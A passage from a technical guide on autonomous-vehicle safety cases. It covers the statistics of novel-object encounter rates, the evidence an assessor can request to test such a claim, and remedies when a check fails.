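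If the true rate equaled the limit, the vehicles would average ten such encounters in 22,000 miles, and the chance of 18 or more would be about 1.4%. The threshold therefore rarely cancels a correct claim. Staff have to keep comparing new encounters with the original list, even after they add the new classes to the training data.

The claim assumes that reviewers noticed practically every rare object. If a second review shows that they noticed only 75%, the operator should lower 2,200 miles to 1,650. The claim also doesn't cover harm, so the safety case needs a second claim about how the current software behaves in novel encounters.

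An assessor can check the claim by asking for the following evidence.

| Evidence to ask for | Sign that the claim has a problem |
|---|---|
| The class rule and the date when staff fixed it | Staff merged classes after seeing the counts, or "other object" contains many different things |
| A second team's labels for the rare objects | The second team finds 55 singletons where the first found 30 |
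| Clips of all classes met up to three times | Some labels are wrong, or one object appears as two encounters |
| Times and places of the rare encounters | Many classes appear several times, but only on one drive |
| A second review of randomly chosen ordinary footage | Rare objects are missing from the log, or a supposed singleton turns out to be common |
| The purpose of each drive | Engineers went looking for more examples of classes they had just found |
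| A prediction for the last 20,000 miles based on the first 80,000 | The last part contains 15 or more novel encounters, when the estimate was about seven |
| Novelty rates with each city or season left out | One city or season has a rate far above the claimed limit |
| Forecasts with several tail indices, if the claim relies on future mileage | The claim holds only with the lowest index |
| The calculation of total risk | The operator added a novelty term to a crash rate from ordinary driving |
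| Tests of the current software on novel objects | The results come from an older version, or engineers had trained the detector on the same objects |
| Counts of novel encounters since release | The number has passed the threshold, or nobody is counting |

The remedy depends on which check fails. If staff changed the class rule after counting, they need to count again under a fixed rule. If one city has a much higher rate, the operator can exclude that city from the claim or give it a separate limit. If the vehicles exceed the threshold after release, the operator should recalculate the risk with the higher observed rate before adding more vehicles.
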